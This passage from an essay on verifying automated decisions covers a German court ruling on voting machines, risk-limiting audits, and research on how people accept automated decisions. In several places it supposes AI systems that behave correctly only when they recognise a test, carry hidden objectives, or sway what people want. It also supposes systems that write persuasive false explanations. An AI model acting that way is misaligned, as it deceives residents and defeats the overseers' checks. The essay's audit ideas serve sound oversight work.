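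The court also considered whether experts could do the checking instead. A federal institute had tested sample machines, and officials had approved the design. The judges held that such tests can't make up for citizens' inability to check, and that publishing the source code would help little, because only specialists could evaluate it. They were especially concerned that one fault in a program could affect every machine that ran it.

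The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, told the court that somebody could program a voting machine to give a party a preset share of the vote in a way that a test election would not reveal. Tests could likewise fail to reveal how an AI system will behave in use if it can recognise when it is being tested.

The ruling doesn't ban electronic voting. The court said a machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to check and then keep the paper for a recount. The court also accepts postal voting, where the public can see less, because it helps more people take part.

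The court applies the principle to elections because it considers them the first and most important step in transferring power from the people to the state. An ambulance service comes much later in that process. If its auditors fail, residents can elect a council that will hire better ones. The comparison with voting machines becomes stronger as an AI system takes over more of government. This is particularly true if the system influences what voters learn or whether they can replace those in charge of it, because the public would then be relying on experts' assurances to protect its only means of correcting those experts.

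### Checking the result without trusting the software

Computer scientists reached a similar view. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed that voting systems should be software-independent, meaning that an unnoticed error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in an election's outcome. In a later version of the paper, Rivest (2008) sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

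Paper ballots marked by voters and counted by a scanner meet the standard because people can recount them by hand, while a touch-screen machine that keeps only electronic records does not. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a detected error in the result without holding the election again. He doubts that testing can replace a paper record, because malicious software might recognise a test and behave correctly during it.

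A full hand count is slow, so officials can use a risk-limiting audit, which checks randomly drawn ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence stays weak, the audit continues to a full hand count, which replaces the reported result. *Auditing Elections* explains that with a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count.

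Lindeman, Stark and Yates, in *BRAVO*, describe a version that needs only the voting machines' reported totals. Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with a score of 1. Each time they draw a ballot for A, they multiply the score by 0.55 ÷ 0.5, or 1.1. Each time they draw a ballot for B, they multiply it by 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. They confirm the result if the score reaches 20.

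If A had only tied, half the draws would raise the score by 10% and half would lower it by 10%, so on average it would stay the same. The auditors would be like a gambler who brings £1 to a fair game and hopes to leave with £20. The chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, which is the 5% risk limit. If A had lost, the chance would be smaller.

If the report is right, the score tends to grow. Its logarithm rises on average by

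0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

per ballot and has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 0.0050 gives about 600 ballots. The number of votes cast doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation, so 600 ballots are expected to be enough for a large town or a whole country. The margin matters much more. For a result of 50.5% to 49.5%, the same calculation gives about 60,000. The actual number also depends on "the luck of the draw", as the election-security group Verified Voting (2020) puts it.

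Anyone can watch officials draw the ballots, read them and do the multiplication, but understanding why the score must reach 20 takes some probability theory. The German court didn't decide whether a statistical audit would satisfy its principle. Sceptics can still ask for a full count, which needs no mathematics beyond addition.

The audit is only as reliable as the paper trail it checks. *Risk-Limiting Audits*, Fryklund's guide for election observers, lists a complete chain of custody among the requirements, meaning a record of who held the ballots at every stage. Appel and Stark (2020) pair these audits with compliance audits, which check whether the paper trail is trustworthy.

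### Looking for a paper record of a goal

A more capable voting machine would be no harder to audit, because its software couldn't change the ink on ballots in a sealed box, and auditors would still need to check about 600 of them. Few ways of checking an AI system have this advantage, although machine-checked proofs do.

Residents could check the city's ambulance service in a similar way, without having to trust the system, its developer or an auditor. Suppose each patient or a relative writes on a paper slip the time the crew reached them, and somebody unconnected with the system seals the slips in a box. The system reports reaching 93% of urgent patients within eight minutes, and the city's standard is 90%. Residents could draw slips in public, multiplying a score by 0.93 ÷ 0.90 for each patient reached in time and by 0.07 ÷ 0.10 for each one who wasn't. Confirming at a 5% risk limit that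 the service had met its standard would take about 540 slips on average.

People would lose some slips and misremember some times, so the check would be less exact than a ballot count. It would also confirm only a result. A city can't draw slips to find out what the system is aiming for, because a goal covers situations that haven't happened yet, such as the calls that will come in after the retirement estate opens. An election count doesn't have this problem, because every ballot has been cast before counting starts.

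The system's parameters are a more promising record, since a published fingerprint would reveal any change to them. But nobody can read a goal from billions of numbers the way a resident can read a ballot. Experts need tools to interpret the numbers, so the public has to trust both the experts and their tools.

Residents could at least check how good the experts are. Before the audit, the council could have somebody outside the auditing team prepare ten copies of the system and toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant a hidden objective in it. That person would seal a list of the altered copies in an envelope, which the council would open in public after the auditors published their findings. An auditor who was guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Anyone could follow this test, though it would only show how well the auditors find planted objectives.

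Rivest's definition of software independence also doesn't cover a voting machine's influence on how people vote, because the correct outcome isn't defined until the voter has chosen. He notes that a machine could sway voters by displaying one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. An AI system that changed what residents wanted from their ambulance service could similarly pass every check against the goal they then chose.

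### What makes people accept automated decisions

Researchers have mostly studied whether people regard automated decisions as fair, which is easier to measure than whether people can verify those decisions. For *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move to another city, a mother seeking a daycare place and a student applying for a master's course. Each then read the authority's decision, which carried either an official's signature or a statement that the process was fully automated.

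The researchers varied the reasons given and asked participants to rate fairness from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with giving no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule for such decisions | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the outcome | +0.74 | +1.10 |
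| Why this application had this outcome | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When given no reasons, people rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than human ones. Reasons specific to the case reduced the difference to about 0.2 points. Of these explanations, stating the general rule is the closest to disclosing a system's goal, as Weinberger proposed, and it helped less than half as much as giving reasons specific to the case.

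The sentence about "applicable regulations" in the first row contains almost no information, yet it made both kinds of decision seem fairer. Participants couldn't check any of the reasons, which the researchers had written without using a real algorithm. They would have given the same rating if the reason had been false but worded the same way.

Good results don't guarantee acceptance. Henning and Langenbach cite research in which people distrusted algorithms that visibly outperformed humans, though in some fields, such as traffic control, people preferred automation. *For me or against me?* uses five studies of decisions in organisations to examine whether people react differently to AI when the outcome favours them. Telling people that a system is certified can narrow the gap in acceptance between AI and human decisions, which suggests that outside audits might increase acceptance too.

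People may value having a say partly for the results it brings. In a laboratory experiment Engel describes, participants earned money at a tedious task and were taxed 30%, with the tax going to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a vote. The more influence a vote offered, the more they paid for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most correctly expected other people to choose recipients they found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to get results they liked.

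Some researchers treat acceptance as a goal in itself. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue that justifying decisions, without full transparency, may be enough for people to perceive AI decision-making as legitimate. They may well be right about perception, and a government needs people to cooperate with its decisions.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn against confusing whether people believe a system is legitimate with whether it is. Volkswagen, for example, had a good reputation until the public learned about its emissions software. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, which seem objective and which people stop questioning once they use them every day.

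A wider capability gap would probably make acceptance even weaker evidence. A more capable dispatch system could write each resident a clear, personal explanation of why an ambulance came late, and residents would probably rate the service as fairer whether or not the explanation was true. They would learn more from the paper slips, because the system doesn't write them.
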